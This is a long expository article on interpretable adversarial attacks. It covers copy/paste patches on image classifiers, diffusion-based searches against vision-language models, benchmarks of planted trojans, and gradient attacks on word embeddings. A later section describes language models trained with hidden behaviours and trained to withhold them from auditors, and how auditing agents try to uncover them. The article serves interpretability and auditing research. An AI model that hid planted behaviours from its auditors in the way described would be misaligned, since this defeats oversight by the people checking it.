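The researchers summarised the error as "Bee ∧ Traffic Light → Fly", where ∧ means "and". Taken literally, this rule means that pasting either object into a photograph of the other should cause the error. The researchers also put bees into pictures of traffic lights, but a later paper from the same group reports that these examples did not cause the intended error. The search also produced different-looking patches for the two cases. It would be more accurate to say that something about a traffic light makes this network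 more likely to classify a picture of a bee as a fly.

This dependence on the original photograph is a strength of the method. Casper and colleagues compared it with class impressions, which are images optimised to represent a class as strongly as possible without a starting photograph. The impressions of flies contained little that resembled a traffic light. Those of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants, although the patches had suggested, correctly, that adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as African. When two classes share most of their features, an image of a typical target doesn't show which small addition would change the classification. But the comparison covered only four pairs of classes, and the people judging the impressions already knew what they were looking for.

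### Earlier copy/paste attacks

Copy/paste attacks are older than this method. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activations from a million images in the classifier InceptionV1 and arranged them on a map, with a synthetic picture to illustrate each area. By comparing the areas that supported two similar classes, they noticed features with more than one use, such as a detector that responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth. They pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the classifier labelled the picture "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the label changed to "baseball".

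*Activation Atlas* tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of each original class, taken from the network's training data. The patches changed the network's answer to the target class in about 2 of every 5 images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. The researchers also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects weren't working just by covering something important. The ideas for the patches came from areas of the map that someone had picked out by eye as promising.

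In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas over labelled concepts that matched when individual neurons in a scene classifier were active. One neuron that contributed to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue, so they coloured the water in a picture blue, and the classifier's answer changed to "grotto". The same edit also worked on several other networks. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" and also detected igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor produced "clean room" in the original network but not in the others. Testing the edits on other networks helped to distinguish a likely bias in the shared training data from a peculiarity of one model. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as proof that a neuron encodes a concept.

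Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with short descriptions in ordinary language. They looked for neurons whose descriptions mixed unrelated things, such as vehicles and animals. Pasting a half-track, a military vehicle with tracks at the back, into an image made the network classify the image as "amphibian". They present this as a vehicle causing an animal label, but ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, so the mistake is much less strange than it looks. An explanation can fail because a person misreads the label as well as because the classifier used a hidden pattern.

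All these attacks needed someone to spot a suspicious feature and test it. The neuron-based methods also could not search for an error between two chosen classes, and were limited to whatever odd associations the neurons happened to reveal.

### SNAFUE: letting the classifier find the natural patch

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method is called SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is a list of activations that represents an image inside a network. SNAFUE uses the attacked classifier's own embeddings to find natural images that resemble a synthetic attack:

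1. For a chosen original class and target class, it makes 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keeps the 10 strongest.
2. It runs these patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier and records each one's activations in the layer just before the final answer.
3. It reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot among the 10 synthetic patches.
4. It finds the 300 natural images whose embeddings are closest to that of any synthetic patch. It skips every image for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten guesses.
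5. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into 50 photographs of the original class and keeps the 10 that raise the target's confidence most.

Step 3 keeps the activations that the synthetic patches have in common, which are more likely to matter to the attack. Each activation's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean across the patches, or zero if that is negative. If an activation takes the values 4, 5 and 6 on three patches, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, so its weight is 0.8. If it takes the values 0, 0 and 6, its weight is zero.

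Step 4 measures closeness by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Casper and colleagues also multiply each synthetic patch's embedding by a score for how well the patch worked. Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's magnitude, so as the formulas are written, this scaling can do little except eliminate the weakest patch.

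The embeddings reduce the computation needed for the search, because the classifier has to process the natural images only once. But the final trial of 300 images also contributes a lot. Trying more natural images improved the results, whereas using anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave about the same results. A useful control would be to test 300 randomly chosen natural images in the same way, which would show how much the synthetic patches and embeddings add to trial and error.

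### How often the natural patches worked

SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that its authors knew of, with three each from Carter's, Hernandez's and the 2021 generator work. In most cases the images showed features similar to those people had found, and some showed new ones. SNAFUE attacked a ResNet18, while Carter had studied InceptionV1 and the 2021 work a ResNet50, so at least those six errors are not limited to one network. Replicating the attacks was still easier than discovering them, because SNAFUE received each pair of classes in advance. Three of the nine attacks also involved only one photograph.

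A much larger test paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with five target classes, the ones that the network most often confused with it. The 5,000 pairs gave 50,000 natural patches, each meant to get photographs of the first class classified as the target. A patch's success rate is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target with the patch, minus the share it assigns to the target without it.

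| Natural patches | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| Similar classes, all 50,000 patches | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, the best patch for each of 5,000 pairs | about 19% |
| Control: pieces of target-class photographs, screened the same way | 10.4% |
| Unrelated classes, all 1,000 patches | 0.1% |

In the control, pasting in part of a real target object worked only about one and a half times as often as SNAFUE's patches, most of which showed something other than the target. That is a respectable result for SNAFUE, but most of its patches usually failed.

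The control did much better than the baseline of 0.0024 in the 2021 comparison, but the conditions were very different. SNAFUE's patches cover about 15 per cent of the image rather than 6, its classes are ones the network already confuses, and it counts only the best patches from a larger pool.

Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This is an easy standard to meet, because each pair had 500 chances, with 10 patches tried on 50 photographs.

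The attacks between unrelated classes were meant to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, such as a jersey for a fire engine. These classes were chosen because a vehicle's vision system that confused them might overlook a pedestrian. The synthetic patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. More than half of the natural patches fooled it at least once, so they had some use but were unreliable.

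This gap has two plausible explanations. A natural image that would work may exist, but the collection lacks it or the embeddings fail to pick it out. Or the synthetic patches may work through details that no natural object has, in which case their recognisable appearance is misleading. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a synthetic patch that works well between unrelated classes is weak evidence that the object it seems to show would cause the same error.

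### What the patches reveal, and where they mislead

Some of the errors that SNAFUE found probably come from the training data. A cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, presumably because its training photographs of cartons often included cats. Similarly, young children make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Other errors seem to come from how the network represents images. It treats black and white birds as evidence for a killer whale, and red or orange cars as evidence for a fiddler crab. Different training photographs might correct the first kind of error, but the second kind has no such obvious source.

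Casper and colleagues also report failures of SNAFUE. When they tried to make a classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter against the target class. Using such a patch is close to pasting in the target itself. The patches that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies had no obvious common theme. For redbones mistaken for vizslas, another breed of brown dog, the patches had too many common themes to single one out: brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass.

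In the last case, the images are natural, the attack works and the set looks coherent, but nobody can say which shared feature is responsible. Pasting in a real photograph rules out a pattern that an optimiser added, but any of the photograph's ordinary features could still be the cause.

SNAFUE still needs a person to name the common feature. The SNAFUE paper describes an attempt to automate this step with BLIP, which captions images, and the 2022 version of ChatGPT, which summarised the captions. The summaries were right about cats and children, named the birds and cars but missed their colours, and gave no common theme for a set of striped objects. Current models would very likely name the features better, but even a good summary of ten pictures doesn't test which feature matters.

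In 2023, Casper and colleagues added a version of the generator attack that retrains the generator instead of altering its internal activations. The retrained generator can produce many patches that cause the same error, and a feature shared by many patches is a better candidate explanation than a feature found in only one. This version and SNAFUE were among the most helpful tools for people trying to find planted trojans.

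### Diffusion models and questions about images

BigGAN dates from 2018, and its successors produce far more convincing images. Most are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers can use them to search over whole scenes as well as patches.

The closest successor to SNAFUE attacks vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for images in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. For each object, a language model first writes 50 prompts for scenes that might cause the mistake. A diffusion model turns each prompt into an image, and the search adjusts the numbers that guide the diffusion model so as to minimise

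−log p("Yes") − log(1 − d).

Here p("Yes") is the probability that the attacked model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and d is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. The second term has the same purpose as the 2021 term that discouraged resemblance to the target. If the object is a leopard and the diffusion model draws one, p might be 0.99 and d 0.95, and the loss is about 3. If it draws something else that gives p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the loss is about 0.16.

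DASH then uses each generated image to find similar real ones in a collection of several billion. It keeps those for which the model answers "Yes" and the detector finds no object, searches for more images like them, and clusters the successes. The explanation is a set of real photographs, and the size of the collection reduces SNAFUE's problem of missing natural images.

Augustin and colleagues also ran the search with only the 50 written prompts, to see what the optimisation adds. For the model PaliGemma, the prompts alone found 1,892 clusters over 380 kinds of object, compared with 3,895 with the optimised images. The prompts tended to find plausible associations, such as waterfalls for "dam". The optimised images also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. Guessing at likely mistakes, whether by a person or a language model, will therefore miss many that a search against the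 model itself can find.

The automatic detector seems reliable enough for this purpose. People checked ten images for each of the 380 objects and found the supposedly absent object in 5.2 per cent of them, while another 7.8 per cent were unclear. A more serious limitation is that each cluster contains only images that fooled the model. Fifty pictures of beads that PaliGemma mistook for leopards show that the error recurs, but they don't show what share of all bead pictures would cause it.

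The clusters don't show what causes the errors either. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, but the beads in the cluster don't have that pattern. The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded, so an explanation that mentions only the picture is incomplete. PaliGemma answered "Yes" about 72 per cent of the time on average over 11 wordings, but 31 per cent of the time for one close to a question from its training.

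Some of the errors carried over to other models. Of the optimised images found for PaliGemma, 43 per cent fooled one version of LLaVA-NeXT, and 15 per cent fooled the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Models that were fooled more often also tended to answer "Yes" more often when the object was there, so part of the difference may reflect a general tendency to answer "Yes". Training PaliGemma on the images DASH found raised its accuracy on a separate test of such errors from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent.

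In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues attack models without using a generator. They collected 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from a large set of web images, pasted them into photographs, and kept those that most often produced a chosen answer. They then searched for the best place to put each one. The method needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. It reached success rates of up to 90 per cent on some tasks, and combining text with graphics raised some rates to close to 100 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with SNAFUE's, because some of the tasks had only two possible answers, such as smiling or not.

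Many of the winning items are easy to interpret. Red and white designs suggested "Japan", and the misspelling "senors" suggested "senior". The study also controls for occlusion better than most earlier work, because it counts an attack only if the model still answers correctly when a plain mask covers the same area. This rules out that the logo worked by hiding part of a face, but it can't show whether the model responded to the logo's colour, shape or meaning.

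Other recent methods use diffusion models to explain classifiers without attacking them. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edits nameable attributes of an image and ranks them by how much they change the classifier's output, alone and in combination. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a one-word prompt to optimise images so that they strongly activate a chosen feature of a classifier. It used a robust ResNet50 for its test on 30 ImageNet classes, half of which had features that people had marked as spurious. As with the group attacks, readable images from a robust network may not reflect how an ordinary network behaves.

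The recognisable feature in an image attack can also be described by a word. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on images generated from prompts that contain ordinary but misleading words, such as "foggy". Anyone can understand the word and look for foggy photographs to check the result. But fog also hides the object, so a model may answer wrongly only because the object is hard to see. A fair test would need a comparison with a plain blur that hides the object just as much.

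## Testing attacks by whether people can find a planted flaw

Nobody can check whether an explanation of an ordinary classifier's mistake is correct, because nobody knows the true cause. In 2023, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting trojans in a classifier, so that they knew which trigger caused each error. They ran various tools on the classifier without supplying the trigger, then showed the resulting images to people, who had to pick the trigger from a list. If the trigger is a fork and people choose "fork", the images have explained the error correctly.

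### Twelve flaws with known causes

The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by poisoning its training data with wrongly labelled examples. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Triggers, with the wrong label each one causes | How often they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star on a wallet (orangutan), strawberry on a red wolf (goose) | 92–98% |
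| Style | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans on a piggy bank (ruler), wood grain on a ladle (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

For the patch trojans, the researchers pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. They blurred the picture's edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to react to sharp-edged squares. For the style trojans, they used a program that repaints a photograph with the colours and texture of another picture, so a whole scene might take on the look of jellybeans. For the natural-feature trojans, they changed only the labels. For example, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them as cicadas.

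Half of the patch and style triggers work on any photograph, and the rest work only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network call a wallet an orangutan, but it should have no effect on a teapot. To teach the network this distinction, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other things and left their labels unchanged.

### Saliency tools and the edge detector

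Saliency tools were given the easiest version of the test. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of them photographs that already contained a patch trigger, so each tool only had to mark the right area. They measured how well each tool's map correlated with the trigger's location, across 100 photographs and two networks. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in a picture and doesn't use the classifier.

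Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

This is a poor result, though the measure is imperfect. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, a map that marks only the mouth is correct but scores low, because the score rewards filling in the whole square. This may favour occlusion, whose maps tend to be blocky. In any case, someone who already has photographs containing the trigger could find the flaw by looking through the ones that the network mislabels. Finding a trigger that appears in none of the available photographs is much harder and requires a tool that makes its own images.

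### Nine tools that make images

Casper and colleagues compared seven existing tools and two new ones. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. These versions targeted either the output neuron for the target class or an internal neuron that contributes to it, and they built the image either from a sum of wave patterns or with a small network that turns pixel positions into colours. A fifth tool, the trojan detection method TABOR, optimises a patch with penalties on its size. A sixth optimises adversarial patches pixel by pixel. The other three were the 2021 feature-level attack, a version of it that retrains the generator, and SNAFUE, which picks natural images. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective.

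The researchers then surveyed 1,000 contractors in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw one tool's images, and the tenth saw all the images together. For every trojan, people chose from eight options, which the researchers had picked to be fairly similar in colour or meaning. The options were words for natural-feature trojans and pictures for the other types. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The averages by type below come from the published scores for each trojan.

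| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack (2021) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level attack, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualisation of target class, small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
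| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualisation of target class, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The feature-level attack did best among the existing tools, and neither of the two new tools beat it. With every tool, people picked the right answer less than half the time, even though they chose from a list of options.

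Some scores are far below chance, which means that the images led people to a wrong answer. The two feature-level attacks are closely related, but 98 per cent of people correctly chose "fork" after seeing the original version's images and only 1 per cent did after seeing the retrained generator's. By contrast, 45 per cent of people correctly chose jellybeans from TABOR's images, which look essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise just looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. A high or low score on a single trojan is therefore hard to interpret.

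The lack of trigger images in SNAFUE's collection of natural images may explain only part of its low score on the patch trojans. When the researchers added the exact trigger pictures to the collection, SNAFUE put the right one among its top ten for only two of the four trojans.

The researchers also tried to replace the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the tool, and its confidence in "fork" was never above 5 per cent. A current vision-language model would probably do much better.

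### Pixel patches against feature-level patches

Of the attacks in this survey, the adversarial pixel patches come closest to being designed only to make the model fail, so they are the ones to compare with the feature-level attack. People found the trigger 30 per cent of the time with the pixel patches and 47 per cent with the feature-level ones.

The whole gap between pixel patches and feature-level patches comes from three triggers: the apple, the sandwich and the donut. Pixel patches scored 1, 3 and 6 per cent on these, and feature-level patches scored 61, 99 and 61 per cent. Both attacks averaged 39 per cent on the other nine trojans.

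The generator may have had an advantage on those three because it was trained on ImageNet, which has classes for Granny Smith apples, cheeseburgers and bagels, though not for any of the natural triggers themselves. Restricting an attack to images that a generator can draw helps most when those images include the trigger.

Twelve trojans are also too few to establish a general advantage. If we treat them as a sample of possible flaws, the average difference is 17 points with a standard error of about 12. Surveying more people wouldn't help much, because the results vary far more between trojans than between groups of people.

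The pixel patches weren't optimised only to fool the classifier. Their optimiser also penalised fine noise and applied random transformations. Without these, the patches would probably have been harder to read, so the survey may understate the difference in readability between feature-level patches and patches optimised only for success. Casper and colleagues also don't report how often the images in the survey fooled the classifier. The survey therefore shows that feature-level patches made some triggers much easier to recognise, but not whether this weakened the attacks, or by how much.

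It is perhaps more surprising that people could interpret the pixel patches. They picked the right answer 90 per cent of the time for the fork and 63 per cent for the green star. When a classifier has one dominant weakness, such as a planted trojan, even an attack designed mostly to fool it may produce a recognizable image of that weakness.

Two of the feature visualisation tools allow a cleaner comparison of restrictions, because both aimed to raise the output for the target class and differed mainly in how they built the image. People did no better than guessing when the images were built from wave patterns, but scored 37 per cent when they were drawn by a small network, which tends to produce smooth, connected shapes. Restricting what an image can be made of therefore has a large effect on how well people can identify the flaw.

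### How closely the test resembles real debugging

Casper and colleagues warn that a planted trojan tends to link its trigger strongly to a label, which may make the trojan much easier to find than a real bug. The patch triggers worked at least 92 per cent of the time, whereas most of the natural patches that SNAFUE found for unplanted errors usually failed.

The strength of the flaw can't be the whole story, though. The natural-feature trojans worked less than half the time, and people identified them from feature-level patches more often than they identified any other type. The style trojans nearly always worked, and no tool reliably revealed them. A likely reason is that most of the tools draw objects or small patches, whereas a style changes the whole picture. This is the usual cost of a hard restriction. (The comparison between types isn't quite fair, because only the natural features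 had words as options.)

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise. Every flaw in the test has a short name, so the benchmark can't measure how many real flaws have one. A classifier that relies on some fine texture might have no nameable trigger. A tool that always draws recognisable objects would then give a misleading answer, whereas a noisy patch would at least look uninformative.

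The tools also received the target class and, where it mattered, the original class. A real investigator checking an ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes wouldn't know which ones to suspect.

Showing only the best ten of 100 images is reasonably fair, because the tool's own objective selected them and any user could do the same without knowing the planted flaw. But it hides how many of the other 90 images showed something else.

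### The competition

The same group turned the benchmark into a competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024 with $8,000 in prizes. Entrants had to beat the 49 per cent record with a new method, or name the triggers of four further trojans the researchers had kept secret. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* calls using trojans a "basic sanity check". It also predicts that methods with strong built-in assumptions about what images look like would do well, because the triggers are things people can recognise.

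That prediction held, at least for first place. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set the new record with an improved version of the attack that retrains the generator. Tagade and Rumbelow instead optimised pixels with very weak restrictions, arguing that stronger ones might make images easier to recognise but less faithful to what the network had learned. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists them last of the four ranked entries, though they named three of the four secret triggers.

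The secret trojans were a better test in one respect, because entrants had to name the trigger instead of choosing it from a list. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries had all four right, two had three, and the one that used SNAFUE had only the spoon. Four entries included the chair, even though that trigger worked on only 17.6 per cent of photographs.

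Both entries that named all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Yun's team looked for differences in which classes the two networks confused. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, is a method for ranking words rather than an attack. It turns each word into a direction in the network's activations, measures how strongly the target class responds to that direction, and ranks words by how much more the trojaned network responds than the clean one. Comparing the two networks is an effective way to find a planted flaw, but it won't work for a flaw that the network acquired in its original training, because then there is no clean copy.

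Moore and Shriver, who worked on the second-placed entry, used a program to caption their images. The captions include a clownfish, a green star, a fork on a plate and three donuts in a bag, and the sandwich was captioned, nearly correctly, as a hamburger. None of the four style captions mentions the style. The one for elephant skin describes a plate of food with a banana, and the one for wood grain describes birds on a branch. Casper and colleagues concluded that the methods together could help people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style trojans "remain elusive".

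### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, using a hidden behaviour instead of a visual trigger. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. One way to extract the word is to start the model's reply with "My secret word is" and let it continue. Another is the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the model into likely next words. For one model, the logit lens showed a clear peak around layers 30 to 37 for "smile", a word the model never wrote. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares methods that need only the model's text with methods that also read its activations.

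Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours that are harder to name than a fork or a secret word, such as growing more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways and, for each way, used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing, which made 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned the model and made ten guesses in its own words. It succeeded if any guess was right. Naming a behaviour from scratch is harder than choosing from eight options, but allowing ten guesses makes the test easier.

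Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most helpful tool, which generated many unfinished texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations generally helped less. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though in one set of 16 runs they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI regulation. In the same case, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times with each of three other tools.

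A steering vector intended to make the models more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Like the images that led 99 per cent of people away from the fork, these admissions were easy to read but wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found something similar in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They trained small add-ons to make models describe their own planted behaviours, and this method detected all seven behaviours they tried. An earlier method missed some of them and consistently reported other behaviours instead.

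AuditBench's tools don't include an optimised attack, so it doesn't extend the comparison between pixel patches and feature-level patches to text. It suggests that any such attack would have to beat a baseline of plain questioning.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this baseline. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following planted rules about ten named fields. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, reading them raised the agent's accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 per cent, and no interpretability tool did better. Without explanations, the best tool, which used gradients to measure how much each field mattered, raised accuracy from 75.0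 to 79.7 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

The gradient method succeeded, while most saliency tools failed on images. Each field in these models already has a name, so knowing where the model is sensitive comes close to knowing what it responds to, which isn't true of a photograph.

Another useful control is a model without the planted flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports ten prompting attacks that seemed to bring out hidden behaviours, but the same behaviours appeared just as often in models where none had been planted. The image benchmark's ten surveys included no such check. A useful one would count how many people choose "fork" after seeing images made for the cicada class of an untampered network.

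### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Planted flaws in language models can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The average difference over the first few tokens of random web text reveals the subject, even though the text is unrelated to it. When this difference was used as a steering vector, a model that had learned false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke with a baking method. An agent with this information identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

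Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects whether tools can find it. They planted three harmless behaviours, one of them a fixation on submarines, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whatever the method. The tools' success still varied widely between methods, so a tool's score on planted flaws depends partly on how they were planted. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw arises.

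*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used errors that nobody had planted. Because these have no known right answer, the researchers tested whether a tool helps an agent predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. One model, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs is much the same kind of test as pasting a traffic light next to a bee.

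Three tools that had helped to find planted behaviours, including sparse autoencoders, gave no improvement on these natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the cause of a natural error is usually something already in the prompt. A planted behaviour, by contrast, often shows up in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can look for that concept. For the natural errors, the tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the error but almost never connected the two.

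## Reading text attacks and soft prompts as words

An attack made of ordinary words would be easier to interpret than an image patch, because a person could read it, but it is harder to find. The gradient shows which slight changes to an image's pixels would raise the model's error, but a word can't be changed slightly, so a search over text has to swap whole words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, far too many to try them all.

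Language models offer a way round this because they first replace each token with a list of numbers, its word vector. An attacker can change these vectors directly, a little at a time, by following the gradient. But almost none of the resulting vectors belong to a word, because the vocabulary occupies only 50,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Researchers have dealt with this by either restricting the directions in which a word vector can move or letting it move freely and translating the result into words afterwards.

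### Moving a word only towards other words

Write w for the vector of one word in a sentence and g for the gradient of the model's error with respect to it. An unrestricted attack can take a single step,

r = ε · g / ‖g‖,

which raises the error fastest for a step of that length. The new vector w + r usually matches no word.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allowed movement only along directions that lead to other real words. If wₖ is the vector of the k-th word in the vocabulary, the direction towards it is

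dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖.

The change is then a weighted sum of these directions, and the attack searches for the weights:

maximise L(w + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …) over all α with ‖α‖ ≤ ε.

A single gradient step solves this approximately by giving each direction a weight proportional to g · dₖ, the rate at which the error rises as the word moves towards word k. To save computation, Sato and colleagues used only the ten nearest words at each position. The direction with the largest weight gives an explanation of the form "the error rises fastest if this word moves towards that one".

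In one of their examples, the classifier correctly labelled as negative a film review that begins "There is really but one thing to say about this sorry movie". The attack changed the word "this" most, moving it toward "that". When Sato and colleagues replaced "this" with "that" in the review, the classifier labelled it positive, even though the rest of the review still said that the film should never have been made.

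Replacing the word tests the explanation because it produces a review that anyone could have typed, whereas the attack only slightly changed a vector. The result shows that the classifier's answer can depend on a word unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film, but not why "that" has this effect.

In another, positive review, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse". This is readable but reveals no flaw, because the change really would make the review less favourable. A readable word attack therefore also needs a check that the correct answer has stayed the same. The unrestricted attack gave much stranger results. For example, the word closest to its direction of movement from "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

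Sato and colleagues wanted to improve classifiers by training them on attacked sentences, so they measured how well this training worked. The table gives the error rates on unattacked text.

| Texts | No attacks in training | Unrestricted attacks | Attacks towards words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| Elec product reviews | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
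| RCV1 news articles | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia encyclopaedia entries | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The restricted attacks worked better for training on four of the five collections, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the restriction to do some harm. This result doesn't show how strong the attacks are, because an attack can be good for training without being strong, and the researchers give typical examples of successful word swaps rather than a success rate.

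The settings suggest that the restriction did weaken each step. The unrestricted attack used ε = 5 and the restricted one ε = 15, though these numbers aren't directly comparable, because one limits the movement and the other limits the weights. The geometry also suggests a weaker step. The vectors had 256 dimensions, so if the gradient were unrelated to the ten allowed directions, a step confined to them would raise the error only about a fifth as much as a free step of the same length, since √(10/256) is about 0.2.

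### One neighbour per word, and fewer words

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, pointed out that Sato's attack can mix many directions and give some of them negative weights. Suppose the word "this" moves with weight 0.5 towards "that", 0.45 towards "these" and −0.6 towards "the", which means away from "the". Describing the move as a change from "this" to "that" leaves out the movement towards "these" and the larger movement away from "the".

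Their own method allows each word at most one neighbour and leaves most words alone:

1. It computes the unrestricted change r for every word in the text.
2. For each word, it looks at the directions to the 15 nearest words and picks the one, u, that is most closely aligned with r. It keeps only the part of r along that direction, (r · u)u.
3. It keeps the largest changes and sets the others to zero. The best results came from discarding 75 per cent of them.

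The second step can discard much of r. If r is at 60 degrees to the best available direction, only half its length remains.

A classifier trained with these sparse attacks classified 93.54 per cent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.58 per cent when trained with either unrestricted attacks or Sato's, and 92.69 per cent when trained without attacks. The much tighter restriction therefore kept nearly all of the training benefit.

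Sparse attacks also produced more natural text than the other two kinds of attack. Barham and Feizi measured this by a language model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts each word better from the words before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9. Sparse attacks raised it to 119.0, unrestricted ones to 122.5 and Sato's to 123.9. By this measure, Sato's attacks produced slightly less natural text than unrestricted attacks, even though every direction they used led to a real word.

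The sparse attacks are still not short explanations. An average review has about 240 words, so changing a quarter of them means changing 60. With all three methods, even at the best settings, most changed vectors also stayed closer to the original word than to any other. The word that a person reads off is only the one the vector moved toward. Saying that the attack "replaced" one word with another is therefore a prediction, which has to be tested by making the replacement and running the model. Barham and Feizi don't report how often the prediction holds, so the loss of attack strength is unmeasured here too.

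### Soft prompts and their nearest words

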